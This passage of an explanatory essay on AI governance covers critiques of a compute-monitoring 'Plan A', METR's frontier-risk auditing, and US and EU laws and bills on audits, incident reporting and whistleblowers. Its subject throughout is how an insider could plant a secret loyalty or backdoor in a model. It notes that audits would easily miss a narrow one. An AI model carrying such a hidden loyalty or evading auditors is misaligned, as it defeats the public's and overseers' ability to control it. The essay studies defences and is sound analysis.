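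Privacy is a more serious problem. Under Plan A, governments would monitor nearly all the world's AI computing to check that nobody is training a forbidden model. It would also ban new advanced models with downloadable weights. One critic calculates that the plan guarantees private use of computing equivalent to only 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while 100 billion could run without that guarantee, a ratio of one to a million. If most business and politics depended on AI, a government that broke the privacy rules could read almost everything.

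The planners reply that surveillance would probably be worse without Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. They also say the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private computing and without the ban on downloadable weights.

Many people doubt that governments would agree to it. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, listed the ten main objections and found that they still didn't cover a large share of readers' responses. The planners expect opposition from the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch. Critics add that China may not think it needs a deal, and that Plan A doesn't explain how the two governments would settle a dispute about what to ban. The planners answer that more limited transparency is compatible with the rest of the plan.

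Another criticism, which applies to any controlling group, is that whoever is powerful enough to carry out Plan A could carry out a version without the protections for everyone else. One of the planners answers that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are much less dangerous than a single dictator. This answer is reasonable, but a committee of nine is usually defended the same way, on the grounds that several members are less dangerous than one dictator.

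### Auditing as a weaker substitute

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at the nonprofit METR supports total research transparency but expects the world will probably have to settle for outside auditing. Full openness would require the most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

The researcher had just spent months on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which examined the danger of companies losing control of their AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to decide in advance what it wanted to argue and justify each question by its connection to that danger. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, and all four companies said they didn't use such designs, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process in detail. A friend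 of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. When the researcher could talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations. In a separate exercise, one METR employee worked inside a company for three weeks and had to hide his reactions in meetings with his own manager.

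This kind of audit can reveal a good deal about a company's overall conduct, but it is poorly suited to catching one of its leaders. If an auditor asked the executive's company whether anybody had tried to plant a secret loyalty, the question would go up the chain of command, perhaps to the executive herself. The METR researcher hopes to go further with embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators would be more likely to catch her if they could read the original orders and training data without her permission and report what they found to somebody outside the company.

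Auditing also depends on companies' consent unless the law requires it. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and closer examination of models before companies use them internally.

### What the law requires and proposes

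By December 2026 some of this was law in parts of the United States and in Europe, but Congress hadn't passed any of its main frontier AI bills. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act passed in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state implements it will matter well beyond California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, concludes that modest rules close to existing industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed.

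The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to its AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the requirement's effect depends on what counts as a serious incident. Incident reports mainly show how a company as a whole behaves. If one executive secretly changes the training data, the change may cause no incident until the model acts on it, and the executive's own company would write the report.

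Rules about internal use address this problem more directly, since a member who captures AI doesn't need to release it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticises one Senate bill for not requiring companies to disclose anything before they train a model or start using it internally. Another bill, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes, would let federal evaluators request companies' own figures on AI-driven development, including how much work AI completes without human review. Those figures would show how many people were still in a position to notice a member trying to capture AI, though they wouldn't identify that member.

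The SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal so far, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations instead. The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI, require companies to keep a specified level of meaningful human oversight. The bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

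The evaluators' tests could reveal a crude secret loyalty but would easily miss a narrow one, as the best current audits do. The evaluators would be more able to catch a plotter if they could also read the record of who ordered what. The rule on human oversight might help more, because it could keep people in jobs where they can refuse an improper order. But government evaluators have less reason to look for loyalty to the government, so they might protect the public better from the invented committee's five executives than from its four officials.

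Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies wouldn't have to follow those parts until July 2028. The White House is moving faster on outside audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If the companies choose and pay these auditors, the auditors may have some of the difficulties that METR had.

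Protection for whistleblowers is the measure most likely to expose one member's defection, because it helps people who have seen a particular order. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says a federal draft from June aims to turn leading state laws on transparency, auditing and retaliation against whistleblowers into national standards. A ban on retaliation can encourage an engineer who received the executive's Friday instruction to report it. If the executive gave the instruction to an AI agent instead, her eight colleagues may be the only people who know about it, and a law written for employees might not cover company directors or government officials. To protect the public from a controlling group, the law would have to cover the group's members too, and let them hand over the log entries that prove what they say.
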